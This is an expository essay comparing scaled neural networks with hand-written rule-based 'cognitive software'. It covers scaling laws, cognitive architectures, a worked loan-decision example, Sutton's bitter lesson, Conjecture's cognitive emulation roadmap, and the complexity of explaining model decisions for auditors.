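# Scaling Deep Learning or Writing Cognitive Software: What Each Does to Interpretability and Auditability

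## Trained networks and written systems: the basic difference

Artificial intelligence systems get their behaviour in two main ways. In a trained network, a program adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the network's outputs fit a body of data. In a written system, people write the decision steps themselves, as rules or code that another person can read. Today's widely used chatbots depend on trained networks, and their makers have improved them largely by scaling, which means enlarging the network, adding data and using more computation for training. Written systems are older and remain common where organisations must apply a fixed policy to many cases.

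A common claim is that scaling makes systems more capable but harder to understand, while existing courts, regulators and auditors can still examine written systems. Richard Sutton's essay on the "bitter lesson" is the best-known argument for methods that scale with computation. The company Conjecture has argued instead for what it calls cognitive software, meaning programs that work through explicit steps and use trained networks sparingly. People often confuse two properties in this dispute, interpretability and auditability. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can work out how a system produces its outputs. Auditability is the degree to which an outsider can check a system against a stated requirement and trace a result to its cause and to those responsible.

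### How training sets the weights

A network is a long chain of arithmetic. The program multiplies the input numbers by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function and passes the results to the next stage, until the last stage produces an output. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are worthless. During training, the program repeatedly makes a prediction, measures the error and adjusts the weights.

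A language model is trained on text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network takes a stretch of text as input and gives a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next in the text. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, and about 2.3 if it was 0.1. For each weight, the program uses calculus to find the direction of change that would lower the loss, then moves the weight slightly in that direction.

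*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes a network named Chinchilla that went through this loop on 1.4 trillion tokens. It processed 1.5 million tokens at a time and later 3 million, so its 70 billion weights went through somewhere between 470,000 and 930,000 rounds of adjustment. People chose the data, the layout of the network, the measure of error and the size of the steps, but they did not choose the value of any weight.

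### What a scaling law predicts

The loss falls with scale so regularly that researchers fit formulas to it. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion weights, and fitted this one:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. The published constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. $E$ estimates the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since text is partly unpredictable. The size term, $A/N^{\alpha}$, is the loss added by using a finite network, and the data term, $B/D^{\beta}$, is the loss added by training it on a finite amount of text. Doubling the weights reduces the size term by about 21% and doubling the tokens reduces the data term by about 18%, but $E$ stays the same however large $N$ and $D$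 become.

For Chinchilla, with $N = 7 \times 10^{10}$ and $D = 1.4 \times 10^{12}$, the sum is

$$1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 \approx 1.937$$

Gopher, an earlier network, had 280 billion weights, four times as many as Chinchilla, but only 300 billion training tokens, for roughly the same total computation. Its size term is smaller, at 0.0521, its data term is larger, at 0.2511, and its predicted loss is 1.993. The typical probability given to the correct next token rises from about 13.6% for Gopher to 14.4% for Chinchilla. Despite this small difference, Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%.

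The published constants are less reliable than their decimal places imply. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of a published chart and refitted the formula. The published constants fitted those points badly, partly because of rounding and partly because the original fitting program had stopped too early, as the original team confirmed. With the refitted constants, the predictions are 1.974 for Chinchilla and 2.000 for Gopher, which preserves their order but halves the gap. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) adds that the formula's predictions get worse the further they are extrapolated from small training runs to large ones.

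The bigger limitation for anyone accountable for a system, though, is that $L$ is an average error over all tokens and does not predict which abilities will appear. Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but did worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, showed no trend, was obscured by noise or jumped suddenly. The 39% figure applies to one collection of tasks and models, and Lourie and colleagues also show that a task can look erratic in one laboratory's set-up and orderly in another's.

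A network's loss gives some information about its abilities but doesn't specify them. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models that reach the same loss on the same mix of training data tend to have similar abilities, even when they differ in size or design. Someone who has already measured how an ability varies with loss can therefore use the loss to estimate that ability. But this relationship differs greatly from task to task, and further training after the main run can change task performance without changing the computation that the scaling law counts, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out. A company can use the scaling law to budget for a lower average error, but not to derive a list of what the finished network will do, which is where an auditor would like to start.

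### How a rule-based system runs

A written system starts with people writing down its behaviour. The simplest example is an ordinary program full of if-statements. A cognitive architecture is a more ambitious written system that specifies the fixed parts of a mind, such as memories, rules and a decision cycle, and how they interact. Soar, one of the oldest such architectures, can't solve any problems until somebody adds rules for a particular task. Its manual separates these rules, called the program, from the architecture, which is the same for every user.

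The rules have an if-part and a then-part. A store called working memory holds the facts of the current situation. In the basic cycle, the system matches every rule's if-part against working memory, selects one rule that fits, fires it (carries out its then-part, which usually changes working memory) and starts again. Three rules are enough for a small lender:

```
Rule 1   IF memory holds a debt and an income but no ratio
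         THEN add ratio = debt / income
Rule 2   IF memory holds a ratio above 0.40 but no decision
         THEN add decision = refuse
Rule 3   IF memory holds a ratio of 0.40 or less but no decision
         THEN add decision = approve
```

An applicant owes 18,000 and earns 40,000 a year. On the first cycle, only rule 1 matches, and it adds a ratio of 0.45 to memory. The ratio makes rule 2 match on the second cycle, and rule 2 adds the refusal. On the third cycle, no rule matches, so the system stops.

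Selection was trivial there because one rule matched at a time. It often isn't. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, reprint a four-rule thermostat from a 1972 book by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. One of its rules turns on the furnace below 70 degrees if the furnace is off; another calls for repairs and turns on an electric heater below 32. On a freezing day with the furnace off both match, and something outside the rules has to settle which goes first. (The thermostat also has no rule for a temperature of exactly 70. A careful reader can find that gap without running anything, which is a fair advertisement for written rules.)

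Architectures settle such conflicts differently. ACT-R, which researchers use mainly to model human behaviour, picks a single rule per cycle, based on how well the rule matches and a number that represents how useful it has been so far (Laird, 2022, *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*). Soar departs from the basic cycle by firing all matching rules in parallel (Laird, 2022, *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*). These rules propose and rate candidate actions, called operators. A fixed procedure then selects one operator, and further rules carry it out. If the ratings don't settle the choice, Soar opens a smaller problem whose goal is to settle it. If the ratings mark several operators as equally good, Soar chooses among them at random. In the manual's example of stacking three blocks, Soar's rules propose six opening moves and the procedure picks one at random. A person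 who reads those rules can learn which moves are possible and why, but not which one Soar will make.

### One loan, two designs

The lender's rules fully explain the refusal, and anyone can find the clause that caused it. The applicant's debt is 45% of income, and rule 2 refuses applicants above 40%. If the debt were 16,000, the ratio would be exactly 40%, so rule 3 would apply and the applicant would get the loan.

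Now suppose the bank trains a small network on its past decisions instead. The network takes the debt $d$ and the income $m$, both in tens of thousands, and training has left it with nine numbers:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 0.9d - 0.3m + 0.2)$$
$$h_2 = \max(0,\ -0.5d + 0.4m - 0.1)$$
$$\text{score} = 2.0h_1 - 1.5h_2 - 0.1$$

The bank refuses when the score is above zero. For a debt of 18,000 and an income of 40,000, $h_1$ is 0.62, $h_2$ is 0.60 and the score is 0.24, so the bank refuses. With a debt of 16,000 the score is −0.27 and the bank lends. Both answers agree with the written rules, but the network contains no clause about 40%. The 0.4 in the middle line affects the limit but is not the limit itself, since changing it to 0.35 moves the effective limit at this income from 42.6% to 39.7%, not to 35%.

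Nine numbers are few enough to work through by hand. As long as $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both above zero, the three lines reduce to refusing when $2.55d - 1.2m + 0.45$ is positive. The effective debt limit is then about 38% for someone who earns 20,000, 43% at 40,000 and 45% at 80,000. An applicant who owes 17,000 on an income of 40,000 gets a loan that rule 2 would have refused. One who owes 7,800 on 20,000, a ratio of 39%, is refused a loan that rule 3 would have approved. Poorer applicants therefore face a stricter limit that nobody at the bank chose.

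One more training step shows how a limit like this comes about. A standard conversion turns the score of 0.24 into a 56% probability of refusal. The bank refused this applicant, according to its records, so the training program raises the probability. With a step size of 0.1, the weight of 2.0 becomes 2.027, and the other eight numbers also change slightly. The program repeats this over thousands of old applications, so the final nine numbers depend on all of them.

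Sumers and colleagues contrast the legible rules of older systems with the "billions of uninterpretable parameters" of language models. The example supports only part of that contrast. A network is not unreadable in principle, since this one can be worked out by hand with some algebra. Experiments would have to show whether anyone can do the same for 70 billion weights. Even where the algebra succeeds, it gives a formula without explaining the reason for it.

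### What an auditor asks

Someone who checks the refusal on behalf of a regulator, or of the applicant, needs answers to four questions:

1. Which requirement applies?
2. Where does the system meet it?
3. Who put that part there?
4. What would have changed the result?

Under either design, the requirement comes from a statute or the bank's own lending policy. The written rules use the policy's terms, so an auditor can compare the two texts directly. With the network, an auditor can compare the policy only with its decisions.

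In the written system, the debt limit is in rule 2, and rule 1 supplies the ratio it checks. Some architectures automatically record which rules produced a result. According to Laird, when a rule in Soar adds an item to working memory, Soar stores a copy of the rule instance that created it, because its learning process needs that record. In the network, the refusal comes from all nine numbers together, and no subset of them is the debt limit.

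Provenance is the record of which data, line of code or person a piece of behaviour came from. Readable rules don't provide this by themselves. However clear Rule 2 is, its author can be identified only if the bank keeps a history of changes. For a network, provenance tends to cover only what went into training. Hoffmann and colleagues report the makeup of Chinchilla's training data in detail, including that training passed over the Wikipedia text about 3.4 times and the GitHub code only 0.13 times. That is a good record of the data, but it can't link a given weight or answer to a document or a person.

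Anyone who can run the network can answer the last question by lowering the debt until the decision flips, which for this applicant happens just below 17,059. The answer is exact and requires no understanding of the weights, though finding it would be harder with two hundred inputs than with the two used here.

### Readable to whom, and checkable by whom

A system can have either interpretability or auditability without the other. If the bank keeps its three rules secret and sends the applicant a letter with no reasons, its staff can easily understand the system, but an outsider cannot check it. The bank might instead use the network and keep the weights secret, but be required to let a regulator submit as many invented applications as it likes. The regulator would then find the sliding limit within an afternoon by testing a grid of debts and incomes, without looking at the weights.

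This distinction fits terms already used in the AI safety literature. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) defines assurance as the ability to verify that a system works as intended, and lists interpretability methods as one means to it, along with oversight of systems in use and bias detection. Usage elsewhere is looser. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2024) notes that many writers treat interpretability and explainability as synonyms, but reserves explainability for models that give an explicit description of where a decision came from.

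When a separate method produces such a description afterwards, the result is a post hoc explanation, which may not match what the model did. Suppose the bank adds a tool that writes refusal letters for the network, and one applicant's letter reads, "Your debt is above 40% of your income." The statement is true and sounds like a reason, but it isn't why the network refused the loan, because the network would have lent at 42.5%. An applicant who relied on the letter would pay off 2,000 when 1,000 would have been enough.

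Testing from outside also becomes less complete as the range of possible inputs grows. A regulator can cover a grid of inputs when a system takes only two numbers. A chatbot accepts any text, so a tester can try only a tiny part of what users might type and has to hope that the chatbot responds similarly to the rest. A reader of three written rules can settle every case at once. This advantage shrinks as the rules multiply and interact, but some of it remains as long as someone can follow how they combine.

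### The range between the two designs

Few real systems are entirely trained or entirely written, and even the standard examples of written systems contain learned parts. ACT-R chooses among rules using a usefulness number that it learns from experience. When a reward arrives, the architecture updates the numbers of the rules that led to it. Soar can update its ratings in a similar way, and it also composes new rules, which people can read but did not write, from the steps it took to solve a smaller problem.

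Designers have also started from the network and moved towards rules. In the logical neural network that Mumuni and Mumuni describe, each unit corresponds to one logical statement, so a reader can state what the connections between units mean. Sumers and colleagues propose a design for language agents, which are systems that use a language model to choose actions. In their design, the model works inside a written framework of memories, permitted actions and a decision loop. In *NL2GenSym* (2025), a language model generates rules from ordinary language and Soar runs them. All of these are hybrid systems, which combine written code with trained networks.

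Where the network sits in a hybrid matters more than how much of the system it makes up. Suppose the bank keeps its three rules and uses a network only to read income from scanned payslips. An applicant who owes 18,000 and earns 48,000 has a ratio of 37.5% and should get the loan. If the network misreads the income as 40,000, rule 1 computes 45% and rule 2 fires as written. The auditor can find the clause that fired but will see nothing wrong with it, because the error lies in the network's weights, and nobody can identify which ones caused it.

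In the reverse arrangement, the network scores the applicants and a written check then blocks any loan to a person whose debt exceeds 40% of income. If the figures that reach the check are right, no applicant above the limit can get a loan, whatever the network's weights are, and an auditor can confirm this by reading one line of code. But if the network turns down an applicant whose debt is 39% of income, that person still has no written rule to contest.

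## The arguments for scaling and for writing cognition as software

The bank could write its lending policy as three rules because the policy was short and the bank had devised it. Nobody has written comparable rules for recognising a face or following a conversation. The argument over scaling is largely about whether people should keep trying, and what they lose if they stop.

### Sutton's argument from cheaper computation

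Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods able to use more computation win in the end, by a large margin. The essay is barely more than a page long. Laid out as premises, it goes roughly like this:

1. The cost of computation falls exponentially, so researchers soon have far more of it than when they started a project.
2. Search (trying out many possible continuations) and learning keep improving as computation grows.
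3. Building in human knowledge helps at first, but the gains level off and can even hold back further progress.
4. Researchers could combine the two approaches, but in practice the approaches compete. Time is short, people get attached to their own method, and built-in knowledge complicates a program in ways that make extra computation harder to use.

If all four hold, anyone planning beyond a single project should choose methods based on search and learning. According to Sutton, the lesson is bitter because these methods beat the ones researchers had hoped would win.

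His historical evidence includes chess, Go and a speech recognition competition that DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored in the 1970s. Some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which estimate an unseen sequence (the words) from a noisy observed one (the sound) and need much more computation. The statistical methods won and, over the following decades, came to dominate language processing. In computer vision, trained networks replaced programs that looked for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed image features.

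Sutton chose these four successes to support his argument, and he doesn't count the cases that went the other way. The vision example also doesn't fully support him. He notes that modern networks still use convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image. Engineers built it in because they knew that an object remains the same object wherever it appears in a picture. So the disagreement is partly about how much human knowledge to build in.

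For interpretability, it matters more that not all of the winning methods Sutton cites are trained networks. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search and only a little on learning. Programmers wrote that search procedure, and other programmers could read it. Sutton's argument that computation wins means we have to accept unreadable weights only if learning also beats written search on the task at hand. That seems true of open-ended language, since nobody knows how to write a search procedure for it, but it doesn't follow for every task.

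Sutton's second, more ambitious lesson is that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries. He argues that these belong to an outside world whose complexity is endless, so people should build in only the methods that can find and capture it. If that's true, people could never write a complete version of a mind, however long they worked.

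It would also make a trained network hard to interpret, although Sutton doesn't draw that conclusion. A network that has captured something irredeemably complex has no short and faithful description. The lender avoids both problems because a lending policy is finite. Much of what governments and companies automate is also finite, and Sutton's second lesson gives no reason to train a network for it.

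Sutton's only remark about understanding in the essay concerns the learning process. He says that when researchers build in their own discoveries, it becomes harder to see how discovery works. He doesn't promise that people will understand what a network has learned.

### Conjecture's argument from ordinary engineering

Conjecture, an AI safety company that Connor Leahy co-founded in 2022, accepted much of this history but drew the opposite conclusion. Its December 2024 roadmap starts from the idea that engineers usually play with something small, learn how it works, and then use that knowledge to build something big and reliable. If they push too far beyond their understanding, things break. Early chemists who didn't understand their materials breathed poisonous fumes or blew themselves up. Programmers who keep adding features to code they don't understand reach a point where every fix causes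 new faults and the program stops improving, which Conjecture called software senescence.

On this view, capability is a sign of understanding because understanding limits what people can build. If someone builds a faster and more manoeuvrable plane than yours, you can reasonably assume they know more about planes. Training breaks this connection, because a company can make a network more capable by adding data and computation without learning anything about how the network works. Outsiders who see the impressive result will then credit the company with knowledge it doesn't have.

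The premise about ordinary engineering is too strong, because people sometimes make useful things before they understand how they work. Aspirin was on sale for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it acts, and engineers built useful steam engines before physicists had a theory of heat. Trained networks do seem unusual in how many new abilities can arise at once from a single change of scale, whereas a larger aspirin factory still makes the same drug.

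Conjecture's best example about testing, the Oracle database, also complicates a simple preference for written code. A former Oracle employee described the database online as millions of lines of poorly documented code, controlled by thousands of flags that interact in undocumented ways. After changing one line, a programmer has to run millions of tests, which takes days, and then fix the thousands of failures. Conjecture argued that AI development is worse, because Oracle's programmers can at least test one piece of the code in isolation. But the database is written software, and by this account nobody understands it. The roadmap's real target is complexity, which people can create in written code as well as in neural networks. Writing the steps down makes it possible to keep a system simple but doesn't guarantee it.

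### The discriminatory line of code

The roadmap makes its argument about responsibility by comparing two ways Facebook could rank its users' posts. If the ranking program were hand-written and someone added a line that cut the popularity of an ethnic minority's posts by 10%, a court could find the line, identify the person who wrote it and the managers who approved it, and clear everybody else. If a trained recommender had the same effect, the company could blame the algorithm, and no one could find where the 10% came from. Conjecture added that careful engineers can prove their good faith in a simple system, which gives them a reason to be careful.

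The example is unusually convenient because the offending line names the minority. A more realistic line might lower the ranking of posts from people who use a certain language setting or a cheap phone. A judge who read that line would see no mention of ethnicity, so they would need figures on how the program treated different groups. An investigator would collect the same figures about a trained recommender.

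Engineers also chose what the trained recommender should maximise, perhaps the time people spend on the site. They chose its data and its tests, and somebody approved the release. An investigator can question all of these people but can't connect any of their decisions to the 10%, which nobody wrote and perhaps nobody noticed. The investigator then has to ask who should have checked rather than who did it, and a legal system has to decide in advance that someone had that duty.

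A readable rule also doesn't guarantee that anyone will be held accountable for it in time. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a simple written calculation produced unlawful welfare debts for years. Conjecture's comparison supports only the narrower claim that written code makes it easier to trace a known harm back to a person, provided that the organisation kept its records and somebody with authority investigates.

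### Keeping track of the opaque parts

Conjecture had proposed its alternative, cognitive emulation, in February 2023. It aimed to build systems that are good at a task for the same reasons people are. These systems would copy the steps of human reasoning without simulating neurons. Each step could run in ordinary code or in a trained network, as long as its output matched that of the human step and nothing unaccounted for happened in the background.

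The company used the word "Magic" for computation that works well although nobody knows how. Its rule was to use as little Magic as possible and to record where each piece is and why it is there. It compared this to Rust, a programming language whose compiler normally prevents certain memory errors. Programmers who need to bypass those checks must mark that code as unsafe, so reviewers know where to look when something goes wrong.

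For the lender that uses a network to read payslips, the rule saves auditors effort. With the network marked as the one opaque part, an auditor who doubts a refusal can go straight to the income figure and compare it with the payslip. But the label doesn't stop a misread income from causing a wrong refusal. It also helps less as the network does more. If a program has five written steps and each is a question to a language model, an auditor can follow the order of the steps but can't see how any of them produces its answer.

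One critic immediately objected that building a system from many components doesn't guarantee any good property, so its builders have to demonstrate each property for their particular architecture. The critic added that printing out its plans doesn't by itself make a system interpretable. Leahy answered that language models were only a stand-in for some store of learned patterns, and that better stores might exist. The aim was to do as much as possible in code and to put bounds on the rest. He also conceded that no theory predicts which tasks code can handle. Networks recognise dogs easily, while writing ordinary code to do it is miserable, but he didn't expect computer scientists to explain the difference in general before they settle P versus NP, the field's most famous open problem. Without such a theory, engineers trying to minimise Magic can't know how much of it a task requires.

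A second objection, from a club-level chess player, was that strong players reportedly look no further ahead than beginners do, and that most of their skill is an intuition about good moves which they can't put into words. If so, a program that played well for human reasons would be opaque in its most important part. Conjecture had partly anticipated this, because its definition of Magic covered much of human intuition. But the objection implies that reasoning the way people do and reasoning in a way people can follow are separate goals, and an engineer may have to choose between them.

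### The five phases of the roadmap

By December 2024, Conjecture had turned the proposal into a sequence of five phases, each less certain than the one before.

| Phase | Aim | State in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure | A hosting platform that takes care of servers, log-ins and databases | Open to users |
| 2. Language | CTAC, a programming language with calls to language models built in | Early proof of concept |
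| 3. Horizontal scaling | Many more components of similar difficulty, without sprawl | Some in-house debugging tools |
| 4. Vertical scaling | Harder components, which people teach step by step | Speculative research |
| 5. Cognitive emulation | Large programs that follow human reasoning | Some work done, details held back |

The second phase borrowed from Ltac, a language in which mathematicians direct the proof-checking program Coq. Ltac has a command that tries a step and, if the step fails, restores the whole proof to its earlier state. Conjecture wanted similar commands for programs that call language models, including one that would make the system review its own recent trace and write comments on it. The trace would be valuable to an auditor, but the comments, like any post hoc explanation, might not match what happened.

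For the third phase, the company pointed to Voyager, a Minecraft-playing system whose language model writes and reuses small programs. The company wanted to control growing libraries of such programs with measures like cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent routes through a piece of code. A routine with two yes-or-no branches scores 3. A low score means one routine is easy to follow, but it doesn't measure how a thousand routines interact, and interactions were the problem with Oracle's flags.

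The fourth phase is the one that would have changed what auditors can know about a trained network. Developers now feed a model large amounts of data and hope that the scores they care about go up. Conjecture wanted to teach a model one item at a time, check whether and how the model had absorbed it, see what else had changed, and undo the step if necessary. Ideally, it would start with an "empty" language model, trained on patterns but not on facts. Ordinary provenance would record what went into the model, and what Conjecture called cognitive provenance would record the generalisations the model drew from it.

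Conjecture couldn't afford to build an empty model, so it worked on fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing network. Leahy explained that even beginning the research would take a computing cluster and a new team, and he had the money for neither. A critic replied that a doctoral student with two graphics processors might make some progress. More money also wouldn't resolve the conceptual difficulty of deciding where patterns end and facts begin. It's hard to say, for example, on which side to put the knowledge that doctors treat patients, or that dropped cups fall. Even complete success would have left the weights uninterpreted, but it would have given auditors a much better record of how each lesson changed the model's behaviour than they can get for Chinchilla from the training data alone.

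### Institutions made for people

Conjecture also favored human-like reasoning because the economy already depends on it, and laws, workplaces and professions have grown up around it. The company argued that existing law can't cope with very advanced AI because the law assumes human limits, and nobody can guarantee that such an AI stays within them. A cognitive emulation would stay within them by design. The company's proposed test was to replace the people in any arrangement with emulations and see whether it still works in much the same way.

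One critic pointed out that people are a poor standard because they are bad at explaining their own decisions, hard to persuade and often unethical. Institutions cope with this through second signatures, cross-examination, licences and the threat of punishment. Some of these safeguards transfer fairly easily to software, since a second program can check the first. Punishment transfers only if it falls on a person responsible for the program.

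The number and speed of emulations are the harder problem. Another critic noted that one emulation working at human speed offers an employer little more than hiring a person would, whereas a thousand of them running a thousand times faster would be a completely different kind of system, doing a million person-years of work in a year. An appeals tribunal that can keep up with human caseworkers would fall behind such a system, even if each step of its reasoning were humanlike.

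A commenter with a background in neuroscience defended the proposal on this point, arguing that engineers can save a program's state, run the same case thousands of times with small changes, and edit the parts that cause errors, which no one can do with a loan officer. That is a reason to prefer software to people, but engineers can do the same with any trained network, so it doesn't justify making the software think like a person.

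Conjecture never claimed its design would prevent misuse. *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, a secondhand digest of Leahy's interviews and essays, includes his warning that a bounded tool could still be dangerous if people removed its limits or ran it in an open-ended loop.

### Legibility under competition

One critic wrote that developers often give up legibility to gain capability, and that nothing in cognitive emulation would stop them. Leahy first replied that anyone who does so is no longer doing cognitive emulation, which he admitted was true but uninteresting. His main answer was that building illegible systems is a political choice, and that preventing it is a job for governance. The critic objected to relying on governance here, because the boundary between legible and illegible systems is fuzzy and the rewards for crossing it are huge. Conjecture was betting both that legible methods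 would turn out roughly competitive and that governments would accept slower progress in exchange for the ability to assign blame.

The other worry was that the project would take too long. In 2023, a commenter who liked the idea guessed that it would take 10 to 15 years, and thought mainstream systems would become catastrophically dangerous within about five. The commenter estimated that Conjecture would need hundreds or thousands of people and at least hundreds of millions of dollars to finish in two or three years, and that it had a few million. Others said the plan resembled what AI researchers had tried, without much success, before deep learning. According to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, Conjecture itself thought a bounded system might do worse than the leading chatbots at some creative tasks, but aimed to make it execute fixed sequences of steps more reliably.

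Leahy accepted that technical work couldn't succeed alone, writing that all the alignment research in the world is irrelevant unless something stops reckless developers. This concession makes the case for cognitive software conditional on rules that restrain other developers. It also means that Sutton and Conjecture disagree less than their readers tend to assume. They could both be right, because Sutton predicts which methods win when researchers compete on performance, while Conjecture recommended what to build in a society that has decided to compete on something else as well.

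In March 2026, Leahy announced that the Conjecture project was ending and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI. The closure followed a change of product in 2025, which *Lessons from Connor Leahy* attributes to limited funding and commercial competition. The closure provides almost no evidence about whether cognitive emulation works, since it was still a research programme without a validated design. It does support the critics who said that a small company couldn't take a slower route than its rivals.

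### More data or better methods

Conjecture's account of progress as feeding more and more data to the same machines is out of date in one respect. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and outsiders' guesses had usually been too high. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes $10^{26}$ operations today would take about $4.6 \times 10^{23}$ in three years ($6^3 = 216$ times fewer).

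So researchers evidently do learn things as models improve, but these can be discoveries about training rather than about the trained network. Chinchilla's makers, for example, worked out a better balance between the size of a network and the amount of text used to train it. They did not learn from this which weights hold the rules of grammar, or why the larger collection of text made the network better at one exam subject and worse at another. An improved training method can even make the network harder to study, if it packs more ability into the same number of weights.

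A more accurate version of Conjecture's claim is therefore that capability no longer depends on understanding the finished system, though it still depends on understanding how to produce one. Sutton would presumably be content with that, since he wanted people to work on methods of discovery. His emphasis on cheap computation fits the recent record less well. But Kaplan also called computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which suggests that the better algorithms come from experiments that use a lot of computation.

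Many researchers doubted in 2025 that scaling up current approaches would lead to artificial general intelligence. About 76% of the 475 respondents to a survey published that year thought it unlikely or very unlikely. The survey appeared in the report of the *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. Many respondents also expected symbolic methods, meaning explicit rules and logic, to supply a substantial share of what human-level reasoning requires. These are opinions, and they predate the models of 2026. The scaling question was also about capability, so someone could answer "unlikely" and still think systems written as software are no easier to audit.

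### How hard an explanation is to compute

Part of the dispute is mathematical. An auditor may ask what would have changed a model's decision, and theorists can work out how the computation needed to answer grows with the size of the model. Barceló, Monet and colleagues did this in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) for three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs.

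Suppose the lender switches to a points system. An applicant gets 3 points for a debt of at most 40% of income, 2 for a steady job, 2 for a guarantor and 1 for an existing account, and needs 6 points for a loan. One applicant has a job and an account but too much debt and no guarantor, which makes 3 points and a refusal. An auditor could ask:

- What is the smallest number of facts that would have to change? Here it is one. Reducing the debt adds 3 points and brings the total to 6, whereas a guarantor would bring it only to 5.
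- What is the smallest set of facts that settles the refusal, whatever the others are? The debt alone does, because everything else adds up to only 5 points.
- How many of the possible applications would succeed? There are 16 combinations of the four facts, and 4 of them reach 6 points.

Anyone can answer by listing the cases when there are four facts, but 40 facts have about a trillion combinations, so the auditor needs a faster method. Whether one exists depends on the kind of model. The points system is a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. A decision diagram is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions in which no question appears twice on the same route. A multilayer network passes its inputs through several stages, as the nine-number loan network did.

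| Question | Decision diagram | Linear model | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that flip the decision | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| Smallest set of facts that settles it | NP-complete | Easy | Harder still ($\Sigma_2^p$-complete) |
| Number of successful combinations | Easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Easy" means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. No known method solves NP-complete problems without exponential growth in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The #P-complete problems are counting problems that are at least as hard. The $\Sigma_2^p$ problems combine two searches, one through the candidate sets of facts and another, for each candidate, to check that no combination of the remaining facts would change the decision.

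It isn't difficult to see why the first question is hard for networks. Let $a$ and $b$ be inputs that are either 0 or 1. Then

$$\max(0,\ a+b-1)$$

is 1 only when both are 1, so it computes "a and b". Similarly, $1-\max(0,\ 1-a-b)$ computes "a or b", and $1-a$ computes "not a". These are the same operations that the loan network used. By stacking them, a programmer can turn any logical formula into a network that approves an application exactly when the formula is true. An auditor with a fast way to find out, for every possible network, whether any change to a refused application would earn a loan could therefore find out whether any given formula can ever be true. That is the original NP-complete problem.

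The linear model avoids this because its inputs never interact. To find the fewest changes needed for approval, the auditor sorts the possible improvements by points and takes the largest first. In a decision diagram, the auditor can trace the routes to approval and count the answers that would have to differ. The smallest set of facts that settles the decision is harder to find in a diagram. The answers along the applicant's own route are enough to settle it, but a smaller set may involve many routes, and finding it can take a long search.

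These results count against networks as a class, but less heavily than the table suggests. They describe the worst case, and trained networks may be easier to analyze than those a theorist can construct. Small models of any class are manageable, as the algebra on the nine-number network showed. Counting is also hard for linear models only when the weights have many digits. If the weights are small whole numbers, a running tally of the possible totals gives the answer quickly.

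They don't show that written systems are easy to explain either. Flow charts and points systems are very restricted kinds of program. Ordinary if-then rules can express any logical formula, just as a network can, so the same questions are hard to answer about a large rule base. General programs with loops are even harder to analyze, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide for every program whether it will stop. A lender who wants quick and exact answers for an auditor has to choose a simple form of model, and writing the model in a programming language doesn't guarantee that it will be simple.

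### A program too large to debug

The last argument predates the dispute and is a problem for both sides. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak asked how large a program capturing everything in a human mind would be, and whether anyone could check it.

Cherniak acknowledges that his estimate is rough. He allows 100,000 entries each for words and concepts, general knowledge, and goals. Memories of events are the largest item. A life of 70 years has about 36 million minutes, and if a person sleeps dreamlessly through a third of them and forgets nine-tenths of the rest, more than two million memories remain. Another 600,000 patterns for sight, the other senses and movement bring the total to about three million elements, and he treats anything up to ten million as plausible. He then checks whether a brain has room for that many. If a fifth of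 the cortex's 50 trillion connections store ten million elements, each element gets a million connections, which could hold about 60 pages of text at one bit per connection.

At 100 program statements per element, ten million elements make a billion statements. Cherniak cites studies that found roughly one error per 100 statements even in properly tested software, which would leave ten million errors in the mind's program. For comparison, the software planned for the US missile defence programme of the 1980s came to about ten million lines. David Parnas, one of the government's advisers on that software, had resigned because he thought no one could ever trust it.

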